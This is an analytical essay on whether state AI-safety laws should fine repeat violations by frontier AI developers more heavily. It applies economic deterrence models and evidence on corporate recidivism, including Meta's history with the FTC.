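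The best evidence for large additional penalties comes from lawsuits. Meta took a charge of $9.89 billion last quarter after agreeing to settle with state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. The charge is 3.8 percent of Meta's annualised revenue, which is above the EU's percentage, and nearly 10,000 times the $1 million cap on the fine that California's attorney general can seek under SB 53. The settlement shows that state attorneys general can obtain far more under other laws. Private plaintiffs could also sue, and if a developer had ignored its own published safety framework, that would help them argue that it was careless. Shareholders in a listed company could sue over false statements about risk.

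Meta's case, however, was about harm that the states said had already happened to children. If a developer skips an evaluation and no disaster follows, it has injured nobody. It will therefore weigh the threat of lawsuits by its own estimate of the chance of a disaster, and a company in a hurry to release a model has probably persuaded itself that the chance is low.

If reputational damage deters developers more than fines do, the size of the increase from a first fine to a second matters much less than either side of the argument assumes. A court's finding that a developer broke its safety promises might cost it $100 million in lost business, so the difference between a $1 million fine and a $3 million fine would be small by comparison. A second finding could cost more than the first because customers would see a pattern, or less because they would already know about the worst of the developer's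 conduct.

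## Does deterrence theory favour charging more for a repeat?

Deterrence theory mostly doesn't favour charging more for a repeat if the first fine is high enough. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to explain why nearly every legal system punishes repeat offenders more heavily, and each explanation depends on fairly special assumptions. Two of those assumptions fit AI developers reasonably well: a first violation may be an honest mistake, and the law may cap the first fine too low to deter.

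### Why the record makes no difference in the standard model

Most of this work starts from Becker (1968), in which the right fine for every violation, first or fifth, is the harm divided by the probability of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell explain why in their survey. Suppose that pollution does $1,000 of harm, and that the state catches every polluter and fines it $1,000. A firm that pollutes anyway must gain more than $1,000 by doing so, so society is better off. The same is true if the firm pollutes again next year, so its record is no reason to charge it more. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, likens repeat offences in this model to repeat purchases of a product.

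A legislature that requires a risk report presumably wants the report every time, so the fine has to exceed b/p whatever the harm turns out to be. Here b is the company's gain from a violation and p is the chance that the state punishes it. If a second violation is worth the same to the company, and the state is just as likely to punish it, a fine high enough to deter the first is also high enough to deter the second.

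A developer's earlier violation can justify a higher fine for a repeat if something changes between the two violations, or if the first fine was too low. Polinsky and Shavell expect fines to be too low fairly often, because governments save money on enforcement by tolerating some violations. Fines under the state AI laws are clearly too low, at least for violations that let a developer release a model sooner.

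### Two violations, worked through

Suppose a firm can break a rule once this year and once next year. Each violation is worth 9 to the firm (in units of, say, $100,000), and p is 0.25 in both years. The firm cares only about money and ignores interest.

With a flat fine of 40, the expected fine is 0.25 × 40 = 10. The firm would lose 1 on average from each violation, so it complies in both years.

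Now suppose that the state charges 20 for a first sanction and 60 for a second, so the average is still 40. We can work out what the firm does by starting with next year.

- If its record is still clean, it faces a fine of 20, with an expected cost of 5. A violation earns it 9 − 5 = 4, so it violates.
- If the state has already caught it once, it faces a fine of 60, with an expected cost of 15. A violation would lose it 6, so it complies and earns nothing.

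A sanction this year therefore costs the firm the 4 that it would otherwise have made next year. The chance of this is 0.25, so the firm counts it as a cost of 0.25 × 4 = 1. Adding everything up, a violation this year is worth

9 − 5 − 0.25 × 4 = 3

This is more than zero, so the firm violates. It violates again the next year unless the state has caught it, so it commits 1.75 violations on average, compared with none under the flat fine. The fine of 60 stops only the quarter of firms that the state has already caught.

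Raising the second fine from 60 to 1,000 would not deter any more violations. A fine of 60 already stops a firm with a record, and a firm still loses only the 4 by having a record. In general, the first violation is worth (1 − p) × (b − p × F_1), which is positive whenever the first fine is below b/p, which is 36 here.

The same holds for a company that expects to operate indefinitely. Endres and Rundshagen (2016), in *Optimal Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, show that under a rising schedule of fines, an offender who gains the same amount from each violation continues until the next fine, multiplied by the probability of sanction, exceeds that gain. A developer that saves $500,000 with each skipped test and faces a 10 percent chance of sanction therefore keeps skipping tests until the fine exceeds $5 million, even if it plans ahead.

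Planning ahead matters if the gains vary. Suppose that this year's violation is worth only 5.5, while next year's is worth 9. The immediate profit is 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1 from risking a record, so the firm complies this year and saves its clean record for next year's violation. Similarly, a developer might publish a minor report on time to save the lower first-offence fine for a violation at an important launch. The rising schedule then prevents only the less important violation.

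### Where a limited amount of punishment does most

*A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2001) finds that the fine for a second violation should be lower than the fine for the first. In its model, the offender can pay only a fixed total, so a higher second fine means a lower first one. The government wants to prevent both violations with as little detection work as possible, and its best policy is to take everything the offender has for the first violation and charge nothing for the second.

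A firm can only pay the second fine if the state has already caught it once, so a dollar in the first fine is more likely to be paid and deters more. With fines of 80 and 0 in the example, a firm that has been caught once can offend again without a fine, but the chance of this is too small to make the first violation worthwhile. The first violation is worth 9 − 20 + 0.25 × 9 = −8.75, so the firm never starts.

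Applying Emons's conditions to four ways of dividing a total of 80 gives these results.

| First fine | Second fine | Average violations per firm when p = 25% | Lowest p that prevents both violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1.75 | 45% |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 22.5% |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 16.6% |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 12.7% |

The rising schedule needs twice the detection rate of the flat fine.

Emons's assumption of limited wealth does not describe large AI developers, which can afford current penalties. The result also requires that everyone can be deterred because, as Emons notes, anyone who commits the first offence regardless will always commit the second, which carries no penalty. But legislators may be willing to punish a new industry only so much, and that limit works in much the same way as limited wealth. New York's caps of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat total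 $4 million over two violations, the same as a flat cap of $2 million per violation. If p is 50 percent and courts impose the maximum, the flat cap deters any developer that would gain less than $1 million from a violation. New York's schedule deters a developer with a clean record only if it would gain less than $500,000, though this threshold rises to $1.5 million once the state has won a case against the developer. Since every developer starts with a clean record, the flat cap would probably prevent more violations.

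Later work weakens the result but does not reverse it. Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, asks whether a government would stick to the falling schedule after the first offence, and finds that equal fines are best when the gain or the harm is large. Motchenkova (2014), in *Cost minimizing sequential punishment policies for repeat offenders*, extends the falling schedule to many periods, but assumes identical offenders whose gains the government can observe perfectly, whereas no attorney general knows how much OpenAI gains from a week's head start.

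### Does the state learn more than the offender?

So far p has been the same for both violations. Dana (2001) argues in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* that p is usually higher for the second, because governments watch known offenders more closely. In one of Dana's examples, a violation does $200 of harm, and the state catches 20 percent of first violations and 30 percent of violations by firms with a record. Dividing the harm by p gives a fine of $1,000 for a first violation and about $667 for a second.

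Inspectors can visit few of the firms they oversee, and they tend to pick those with bad records. They also know their way around a past offender's documents, which makes the next investigation cheaper. And when they catch a known offender again, they are more likely to dig into its past. Dana imagines two companies that each have one old violation the state never found. The state has a 20 percent chance of catching either company's next violation. If it does, it has a 10 percent chance of also finding the old violation at the company with a record, but only a 1 percent chance at the other. The right fines for the new violation are then $909 and $990. (Dana prints $999 for the company with the clean record, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

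Dana considers the argument strongest for regulatory offences, where nobody may notice a violation until an inspector looks. A quietly skipped safety test fits that description, but a missing report does not, because it is as easy to spot at a company with a clean record as at any other.

Suppose the state learns enough about a developer from a first lawsuit to raise its chance of detecting a skipped test from 10 to 30 percent. If the developer saves $500,000 by skipping a test, the fine needed to deter it falls from $5 million to about $1.7 million. Dana would conclude that the state can charge less for a repeat. But California's flat $1 million cap is too low to deter the developer at either detection rate. Under that cap, better detection would raise the expected fine from $100,000 to $300,000, as much as New York's increase to $3 million for a repeat would at the old detection rate. With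 both, the expected fine would be $900,000, which is more than the developer saves, so it would run the test.

Offenders may learn too. Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, shows that fines should rise if offenders learn more about avoiding detection than the state learns about catching them. The exact condition is

E / (2 − p) + X > L

Suppose a violation does harm of 9 and an offender's initial chance of being detected is 25 percent. Practice lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, and having been through a conviction lowers it by another 5. If the state's knowledge of the offender raises it by 2 points, the state catches 17 percent of violations by convicted offenders, and a first fine of about 39 and a second of about 53 give the right deterrence. If that knowledge raises the chance by 15 points instead, the second fine should be only 30.

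Mungan has in mind offences such as speeding and littering, where studying individual offenders isn't worth the time. AI regulation is close to the opposite. The state will know each of its few developers, and a first lawsuit may show it for the first time how one of them makes release decisions. The developer also learns, for example, which kinds of promise the attorney general is prepared to sue over. The state probably learns more, because it starts out knowing so little. If so, Mungan's argument counts against escalation for AI developers.

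Dana does offer two arguments for raising the legal penalty. First, reputational damage shrinks with each offence, so rising fines may only keep the total penalty constant. If a first court finding costs a developer $100 million in lost business and a second costs $98 million, the increase in the fine from $1 million to $3 million exactly makes up the difference. Such a match is unlikely, since losses on this scale could easily change by more than the whole fine. Second, a rising penalty, especially one that turns criminal, marks the conduct as wrong and not merely expensive. This may matter to a developer's employees, who can refuse to go along with a violation or report it.

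### What a second violation reveals about the company

A repeat offence may also be evidence about the kind of person who commits it. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, split the gain from an offence into a part that society accepts and a part that it does not. A speeding driver saves time, which society counts as a benefit and which is worth more on the way to hospital than on the way to golf. The driver may also enjoy frightening other people, which society does not count as a benefit. The court cannot observe this enjoyment, but if it is a lasting trait, people who speed repeatedly are more likely to have it. A higher fine for repeat offenders therefore targets them without raising the fine for everyone else.

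In the numerical example, each person's acceptable gain varies between periods and is either $5,000 or $10,000, while their illicit gain stays the same at either $15,000 or $25,000. The harm is $7,500 and the state catches everyone. A rising schedule produces a net social benefit of $1,875 per person, compared with $1,250 for the best flat fine. If instead the acceptable gain stays the same and the illicit gain varies with the driver's mood or passengers, a falling schedule produces $1,562, the flat fine still produces $1,250 and the rising schedule produces $625. If both gains vary, or if neither does, a flat fine is best.

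So the answer depends on whether the motive for a violation lasts. An AI developer might skip a review to release an urgent security fix, which most people would accept, or to beat a rival to market. If its managers always put speed first, a second violation is evidence of that attitude and justifies a higher fine. But the second violation mostly reflects competitive pressure at the time if the temptation comes and goes with rivals' launches. Both explanations are plausible, but internal emails and testimony from former staff give a regulator with eight companies to watch better evidence of their attitudes than a count of past fines.

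### Saving on punishment

In Miceli's own model, the regulator does not know how large a fine it needs. A small fine stops some offenders, others need a larger one, and no fine that the law permits will stop the rest. Punishment is also costly to society. A high first fine is therefore wasteful, because the state has to keep imposing it on offenders it cannot deter. It may be cheaper to leave the first offence unpunished, see who offends, and raise the fine only for them.

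Whether charging more for a repeat is cheaper depends on how many offenders can be deterred. Suppose the harm is 2, the larger of the two deterrable gains is 3, and each unit of fine costs society one unit to impose. Charging nothing for the first offence and 3 for the second then costs less than charging 6 for the first and nothing for the second if fewer than 60 percent of potential offenders are deterrable, and costs more if over 60 percent are. New York's pattern of a modest first fine and a larger second one is never the cheapest option in this model.

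Endres and Rundshagen get a more general result by letting offenders' careers continue indefinitely. Models that stop after two periods can favour falling fines because everyone knows which offence is the last. Without a known end, a falling schedule is never better than a flat one, and the schedule that holds crime at any chosen level with the least punishment rises steeply. The first few offences carry no fine, at most one carries an intermediate fine, and every later one carries the maximum. Compared with a flat fine that allows the same total number of offences, this schedule prevents fewer offences by people with short records and more by people with long records.

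The assumption of an indefinite time horizon fits companies, but the assumption that punishment is costly fits them less well. Imprisoning someone is expensive, whereas a fine paid by Google to the State of New York only transfers money. The main expense is the lawsuit, which takes roughly the same staff time whether the cap is $1 million or $3 million. That expense is a decent reason to send a warning letter before suing, but it does little to justify a low cap once the state has decided to sue.

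The goal of these models is also a problem. They minimise the combined cost of crime and punishment, so they accept some crime in return for less punishment. Endres and Rundshagen find that the best level of crime may be higher with rising fines than with flat ones. This might be acceptable for late paperwork, but it is much harder to accept when a developer releases a dangerous model without testing it, because even a single unpunished offence could do unacceptable harm.

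Miceli suggests that harsh punishment may also be politically difficult, because juries and prosecutors are reluctant to impose it for a first offence and become less so when the offender defies them. This seems likely to apply to AI developers, since the courts choose the actual fine and no court has yet imposed one. Miceli acknowledges the limits of the economic explanation, and ends by suspecting that rising penalties are so common because they just "feel right".

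### The record as a second penalty

In the two-period example, a record did the firm very little harm, because the firm could always stop offending. But *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) describes a case where the record itself acts as an extra penalty, because the offender knows that a sanction today will also make any later sanction heavier.

This is most useful when the law caps the fine just below what is needed. If b is still 9 and p is still 0.25, but the state can charge at most 34, the expected fine is 8.5, so the firm makes 0.5 from each violation and commits both. The state could instead promise to charge only 20 next year if the firm's record is still clean.

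- If the firm violates this year, it makes 0.5 now. Next year it makes another 0.5 if the state caught it and 4 if not. The total is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.625.
- If the firm complies this year, it makes 4 next year.

It therefore complies this year, and violations fall from two to one because the state lowered a fine. Anyone caught twice pays 34 both times, so no offender's fine ever goes up. Mungan points out that repeat offenders are not usually punished this way. The state also needs to know how long a firm has gone without a violation, which is easy with so few developers.

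Müller and Schmitz's *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted* studies a cap that applies only to the first fine. It finds that the legislature should typically fine repeat offenders more than their second offence alone would justify, because the threat of a large second fine helps deter the first offence. This is the best theoretical argument for New York's higher fine for repeat violations, or for a larger increase.

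But the threat has to matter to a firm that can avoid it by complying from then on. It might matter because gains vary or, probably more importantly for AI developers, because firms can break the rule by accident. If a firm with a record has a 10 percent chance of an accidental violation next year, the schedule of 20 and then 60 adds 0.1 × 0.25 × 60 = 1.5 to the cost of having a record, which is too little to change what the firm does. A second fine of 1,000 would add 25 instead. A sanction this year would then cost the firm 29 in later losses, or 7.25 after multiplying by p. That is more than the 4 it makes from violating this year, so it would comply.

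A developer with eleven filings a year, under a law that no court has interpreted, cannot be sure of a year without violations however hard it tries. If the second fine is very large, it therefore has good reason to avoid a first sanction. But the same schedule of fines would ruin a careful company that had two accidents, and would push such a company to overspend on lawyers.

### First violations as honest mistakes

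*An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) begins with a taxpayer who has failed to report some income. The tax office can't tell whether the taxpayer cheated or forgot. It would like to be lenient towards people who forgot, but if it is, others will cheat and say that they forgot. It can't solve this problem with a single tax return, but it can over many, because people who only make mistakes make them at a predictable rate. It can leave alone anyone whose record is reasonable and punish those whose record is worse than accidents would explain, and taxpayers who know this won't cheat.

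The same calculation works for AI developers. Suppose that a careful developer has eleven obligations a year and misses each one by accident 5 percent of the time, and that the state notices every miss. The developer has a 43 percent chance of at least one miss in a year, but only a 1.5 percent chance of three or more. A developer that deliberately skips each obligation half the time has a 97 percent chance of three or more. The state can therefore infer a great deal about a developer's intentions from three misses in a year, but very little from one.

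Courts also make mistakes. Chu, Hu and Huang (2000), whose model Emons summarises, count punishing innocent people as a harm to society. If a court wrongly convicts a law-abiding company 5 percent of the time, it wrongly convicts the same company twice in a row only once in 400 times. Moving some of the penalty from the first conviction to the second therefore reduces the burden on innocent companies, and in their model a small shift does not weaken deterrence. In the two-period example, the first fine could fall from 40 to 37 and still deter both violations, because the minimum is 36. Mungan objects that Chu, Hu and Huang compared rising fines only with flat ones, so their result doesn't rule out falling fines.

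In *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, Emons (2007) assumes that offenders have limited wealth and that people sometimes break the rule by accident. He finds that fines should fall with repetition if the gain from breaking the rule is small, and rise if it is large. Rising fines help because people who try to comply still have accidents, and mostly pay the first fine for them. A low first fine makes complying cheaper, so more people choose to do it. Mungan points out that this relies on offenders choosing once and for all between always breaking the rule on purpose and never doing so. But an AI developer can be careful about biosecurity tests and careless about deadlines, or change its mind when a rival releases something.

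The argument for escalation that best fits AI developers is the one based on honest mistakes. Even a company with a large legal department can misjudge how a court will read the vaguer terms of a new statute.

The excuse covers only unclear duties, and a duty to file a report on the day of release is clear. Dana notes that some people break a rule the first time without knowing about it, but nobody can claim that the second time. A court ruling against one developer would also put all the others on notice, so the case for a lenient first fine should weaken as rulings accumulate.

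Rubinstein's solution also depends on offenders caring about the long run. If a developer believes that the next year or two will decide who dominates the industry, a heavier fine in the third year will do little to deter it.

### Sorting companies by how closely the state inspects them

Companies often comply with environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In Winston Harrington's 1988 explanation, now the standard model of dynamic enforcement, the state inspects and penalises companies more heavily when their recent record is bad. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes the model and reports a laboratory test of it.

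In this version of the model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. Each period, it inspects 20 percent of the lightly watched group and fines violators 50. It inspects half of the heavily watched group and fines violators 300. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the heavy group. A firm found complying in the heavy group has a 90 percent chance of moving back.

Compliance costs 200 per period. In the light group the expected fine is 10, so the firm violates. In the heavy group the expected fine is 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate there too. But complying in the heavy group also gives the firm a 45 percent chance of returning to the light group, because the regulator inspects half the time and releases 90 percent of the compliant firms it inspects. With future costs discounted by 10 percent per period, being in the heavy group costs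 the firm about 277 more than being in the light group. The chance of leaving is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112. Subtracting that from 200 leaves a net compliance cost of about 88, which is less than the expected fine of 150, so the firm complies.

A firm like this spends about 31 percent of its time in the heavy group, and complies during that time. The regulator inspects it in about 29 percent of periods overall. If the regulator instead inspected every firm at that rate and always charged the full 300, the expected fine would be 88 and no firm would ever comply. Sorting the firms achieves about 31 percent compliance with the same number of inspections.

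It does so by letting firms in the light group break the rules, which is an odd way to treat companies with good records. Firms with very high compliance costs never comply in either group. If the chance of moving back to the light group falls from 90 to 10 percent, complying in the heavy group is no longer worth it.

People respond less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University play the firm for small cash payments. The model predicts no compliance in the light group and full compliance in the heavy one, but actual compliance was 11 percent and 63 percent. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the model's result may not hold if the regulator doesn't know each firm's compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers a different explanation of why firms comply, which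 is that regulators overlook some violations in exchange for better behaviour elsewhere.

A state could probably use this to get AI developers to run safety evaluations, but probably not to get them to delay releases. In the experiment's version of the model, firms in the heavy group comply as long as compliance costs less than about 350. If the heavier fine is New York's $3 million and everything else scales with it, that threshold becomes about $3.5 million. Most safety evaluations would cost less than this, but a one-week release delay costing $6 million or more would not.

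The laws would also need to change. New York has a higher fine for repeat offenders, but it doesn't inspect them more often or give them a way to earn back a clean record. Cason and Gangadharan mention a known danger that if bad records are permanent and inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms by mistake, every firm ends up with one. Under New York's law, every developer might eventually have a first violation on file, and the step schedule would then become a flat cap of $3 million.

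### A schedule for AI developers

Deterrence theory supports different penalties for different duties. New York's $1 million cap for a first violation is already high enough to deter most failures to report. A court can therefore be lenient about a first failure and reserve penalties of up to $3 million for a developer that repeatedly fails to report, an approach that models of honest mistakes support.

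Neither of New York's caps is nearly high enough to deter a developer from bringing a release forward by a week, and a higher fine for a repeat violation doesn't make up for a first fine that is too low. If a legislature can't raise the first cap, deterrence models with capped fines support setting the second much higher than $3 million and monitoring offenders closely until they have earned lighter oversight.

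A lower fine for a first violation makes sense only when the state can't tell whether the violation was a mistake or deliberate. If emails show that managers knew the company had promised to run a test and decided to release the model without it, the court doesn't need a second violation to tell that the first was deliberate, and it has no reason to impose the lower fine.

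## How often do companies that have been fined offend again?

In the best-known counts of corporate crime, repeat offenders make up 5 to 20 percent of the companies or cases. The true rate is probably higher, because authorities miss many offences. Repeat violations are routine where inspectors visit regularly.

### The main counts

The most quoted figure comes from Lisa Monaco, then the second-ranking official at the US Justice Department. In October 2021 she announced a study of corporate repeat offending and said that 10 to 20 percent of significant corporate resolutions involved a company with an earlier pretrial resolution (reported by the law firm Ropes & Gray, 2021). In a pretrial resolution, prosecutors agree to drop or postpone charges if the company meets certain conditions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), a business lobby, objected that the policies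 she announced that day did not seem to be "supported by data".

A later count, Claypool's *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), puts the figure at 15 percent for the Justice Department's leniency agreements with large corporations, in the middle of Monaco's range. Claypool works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants more prosecutions. *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) gives a much lower rate for foreign bribery alone.

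Most academic work follows a set of companies over many years. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 such studies from the United States, Europe and Australia. One of them, by Hunter (2023), covers 2,952 British companies with environmental offences. A group of 528 companies committed 2,442 of the 4,866 violations. The other 2,424 companies committed the remaining 2,424, presumably one each, so about 18 percent of the companies offended more than once.

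| Source | Cases or companies counted | Date or period | Definition of a repeat offender | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco, in Ropes & Gray | Significant US corporate resolutions | Stated in 2021 | Company with an earlier pretrial resolution | 10–20% of cases |
| Claypool | US leniency agreements with large corporations | Published in 2025 | Company with an earlier offence | 15% of agreements |
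| Today's General Counsel | 240 companies that US authorities pursued for foreign bribery | Up to September 2021 | Company pursued twice for foreign bribery | 5.5% of companies |
| Hunter, in Kluin and colleagues | 2,952 British companies with environmental offences | 2000–2016 | Company with more than one offence | About 18% of companies |

The two Justice Department figures are shares of cases, not companies, so a few frequent offenders can make them high even if most companies never offend again. Suppose prosecutors settle 100 cases with 85 companies, of which 80 appear once and five appear four times each. In 15 of the cases, the company already has a record, but only five of the 85 companies, or 6 percent, offend again.

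Several studies in the review find that offences are concentrated in a small share of companies. Simpson and colleagues (2025) tracked 3,385 large American companies from 1996 to 2013 and counted alleged offences involving fraud, bribery, the environment and anti-competitive conduct. Nearly 85 percent of the companies never or almost never offended, while the worst had 138 incidents.

By contrast, repeat violations were common in a Dutch study of 567 companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Inspectors found 11,079 violations between 2007 and 2021, or about 20 per company. The 11 percent of companies with at least 40 violations committed a third of them, but even the less frequent offenders usually had several. Frontier developers make many filings each year, so they will probably resemble these chemical companies more than those in the bribery count.

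### Why the counts mislead

Large companies have more chances to break the law. Kluin and colleagues describe a study of American paper, oil and steel companies in which those with more facilities had more environmental violations in total but a lower rate of violations. A company with 100 factories could be more careful than one with two and still have a longer record. Similarly, a developer that releases twelve models a year has more opportunities to miss a report than one that releases two.

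The second offence may also have nothing to do with the first. If a bank's traders rig a market in London and its branch managers mis-sell loans in Ohio ten years later, the bank is a repeat offender in a simple count, even though the two groups may never have met. Closer supervision also raises the count, because inspectors tend to return after finding a serious violation and may find others on the second visit.

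Other problems make the rates too low. The most important is that a company counts as a repeat offender only if the authorities catch it again. Suppose that each violation has a 10 percent chance of being sanctioned and that every fined company commits one or two more. The authorities would then catch between 10 and 19 percent of the companies a second time. A recorded rate in Monaco's range is therefore compatible with a true rate of 100 percent.

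The recorded rate also depends on how actively governments enforce the law. According to Claypool, the Justice Department successfully prosecuted only 80 corporations in fiscal year 2024, the fewest in three decades. When prosecutors bring fewer cases, they catch fewer repeat offenders, even if companies behave no better. About 70 percent of the 4,946 corporations that the federal government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees. Some firms of that size will have closed before they could offend again, so their record is weak evidence of how often companies like Google reoffend.

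Counting offences by legal entity can miss repeat offending within a corporate group. An Australian study by Bartlett and colleagues (2020), also in the review, examined 33 corporate groups with 1,908 subsidiaries and found that the subsidiaries committed most of the offences. If five subsidiaries of the same parent each break a rule once, a count by legal entity shows five first offences, even though four of them are repeats for the group.

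Even specialists define repeat offending differently. An issue of PYMNTS's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2026) on the subject points out that whether competition law has a problem with repeat offending depends partly on how enforcers define earlier wrongdoing. A narrow definition covers only companies that broke the law again after the authorities had caught them. The law firm Hausfeld describes a broader definition, preferred by some scholars, that also includes companies that fix prices in several markets at once or whose earlier offence is too old to count.

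To judge whether fines work, we would need to know how often the same companies would have offended without them, which even a perfect count of repeat offences would not show. Several studies in the review find that companies with past violations are more likely to offend in future. But Simpson and Schell (2009) followed 55 companies over time and found that the same companies had fewer workplace safety violations in the years after a violation. Both results can be true if offenders break the rules more often than other companies but improve somewhat after a penalty. The improvement may also be partly due to chance, since inspectors are most likely to penalise a company in an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

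### Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission

Facebook's dispute with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, is probably the closest precedent for AI developers. Facebook is a very rich technology company, and the FTC accused it of breaking promises and making misleading statements.

The FTC filed its first complaint against Facebook in 2011 and secured an order in 2012 that prohibited the company from misrepresenting how it protected and shared personal information, and required it to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. The FTC can seek large penalties if the company then breaches an order. American privacy law thus already had sanctions that rose steeply, from no fine for a first violation to potentially billions of dollars for a second.

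The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook breached the order within months. Four months after the order became final, the company removed a notice from its main privacy page telling users that apps their friends used could see their information, but it kept sharing the information. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting outside developers collect data about the friends of their apps' users, but according to the FTC it did not fully stop until at least June 2018. The FTC also alleged that whether Facebook enforced its rules against a developer often depended on whether it was making money from that developer.

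Facebook settled in July 2019 for $5 billion, then the largest penalty any company had paid for violating consumers' privacy. That was 9 percent of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, three times the EU AI Act's 3 percent cap for providers of general-purpose models. But the alleged violations went back more than six years, so the penalty came to roughly $760 million for each year. Most of the company's revenue came from advertising targeted with users' information.

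Investors seem to have considered even a $5 billion penalty affordable for Facebook. The company's shares rose the day after it told investors in April 2019 to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. They rose again, by nearly 2 percent, on July 12, when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved a $5 billion settlement. These rises don't show that investors thought the penalty cost nothing, because by July they had known about it for months, and the settlement removed the risk of something worse, such as limits on how Facebook used data for advertising.

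Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, and Consumer Reports (2019) called it "not enough to make a real difference". Besides the fine, the settlement required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board, accept closer monitoring by an outside assessor, and review the privacy risks of every new product before launch. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

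In May 2023 the FTC (2023) took action for a third time. It alleged that Facebook had breached both orders by giving some app developers access to private data after promising in 2018 to cut them off. It also alleged that Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, and that the outside assessor had found several gaps in the privacy programme. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the company, by then called Meta, dismissed the move as "a political stunt". Its lawyer told an FTC (2024) hearing that Meta "vigorously" disputed the allegations.

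Facebook's history is only weak evidence that the $5 billion penalty failed to deter it. The alleged deception about Messenger Kids ended in mid-2019, around the time of the settlement, and the alleged sharing with developers ended in mid-2020, only months after the second order took effect. Only the gaps in the privacy programme clearly concern Facebook's conduct under the new order, and a flawed programme is less serious than years of deception. The history is much stronger evidence that the 2012 order, which carried no fine but exposed Facebook to a very large one, did not deter the company.

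In 2023, instead of seeking a larger fine, the FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18 and to stop it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta sued to block the proceeding. A federal appeals court refused to pause it in March 2024 (Mehrotra, 2024), but MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025) describes a later ruling that let Meta's challenge go ahead. The two sides were still arguing in November 2026 about whether the FTC or a court had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If a company can afford good lawyers, a third sanction may come many years after the alleged violation or not at all.

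Another penalty followed in October 2026, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The case arose because Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that jurors found 26 willful lies. They counted more than 43 million violations, and at the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $219.5 billion before the judge reduced it. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty* (Vanian, 2026) reported that the judge cited the "duration and repetition of the conduct" and the involvement of senior leaders. Meta said it would appeal, and ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reported that the company's lawyers had called the evidence outdated.

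Much of the New Mexico case against Meta concerned the same scandal that led to the FTC's $5 billion penalty in 2019. The judgment therefore punished Meta again for old conduct and is weak evidence of whether the company reoffended, though a simple count of penalties would treat it as a repeat offence.

### Why companies reoffend, and what a higher fine can change

The simplest explanation for reoffending is that the fine was smaller than the gain. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin find that repeat offending by public companies is rising, and that repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders but receive smaller fines relative to their size. Studies reviewed by Kluin and colleagues also link offending to pressure to meet shareholders' expectations, which increases the gain from a violation. A higher fine addresses this problem directly if the company has a reasonable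 chance of having to pay it. The reviewed studies had mixed results on whether sanctions reduce reoffending.

A fine larger than the company's gain from a violation can still fail to deter managers, because they decide whether to comply but shareholders pay the fine. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion, and the manager in charge of a launch owns $20 million of its shares and will receive a $500,000 bonus if the model is released this quarter. A $3 million fine would reduce the value of the manager's shares by $60, and a $1.5 billion fine would reduce it by $30,000. The fine would have to be $25 billion to cost the manager as much as the bonus is worth, even if the company were certain to pay it.

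The evidence for this explanation is indirect but fairly good. In the review, some studies find more offending at companies that pay their executives more, and Simpson and Koper (1997) find less offending after a change of chief executive. In the foreign bribery cases, 13 companies offended again, but none of the prosecuted individuals did. Today's General Counsel suggests that they had probably lost their jobs and could not find another that gave them the opportunity to offend again.

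A higher fine helps here only if the board passes some of the cost on to managers, for example by cutting bonuses or dismissing those responsible. Requiring Zuckerberg to personally certify Facebook's compliance was an attempt to put pressure on the decision-maker directly. But Facebook fits the explanation badly, because Zuckerberg controlled the company and owned more than a tenth of its shares, so the $5 billion penalty cost him over $500 million on paper. Founders who still own a large part of an AI developer will also lose much more from a big fine than hired managers do.

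Staff turnover could also lead to repeat offences, because employees who went through the first case may be replaced by people who don't know what went wrong. The evidence for this is thin, though, and the finding on chief executives suggests that replacing leaders may help. Young companies may be more at risk because they have fewer established procedures. Hunter found that companies that were newer at the time of their first environmental offence were more likely to offend again, which is a concern for AI because several leading developers are about a decade old or younger. A higher fine gives a company a reason to write down its procedures and train new staff, but it can't ensure that new employees know what their predecessors promised.

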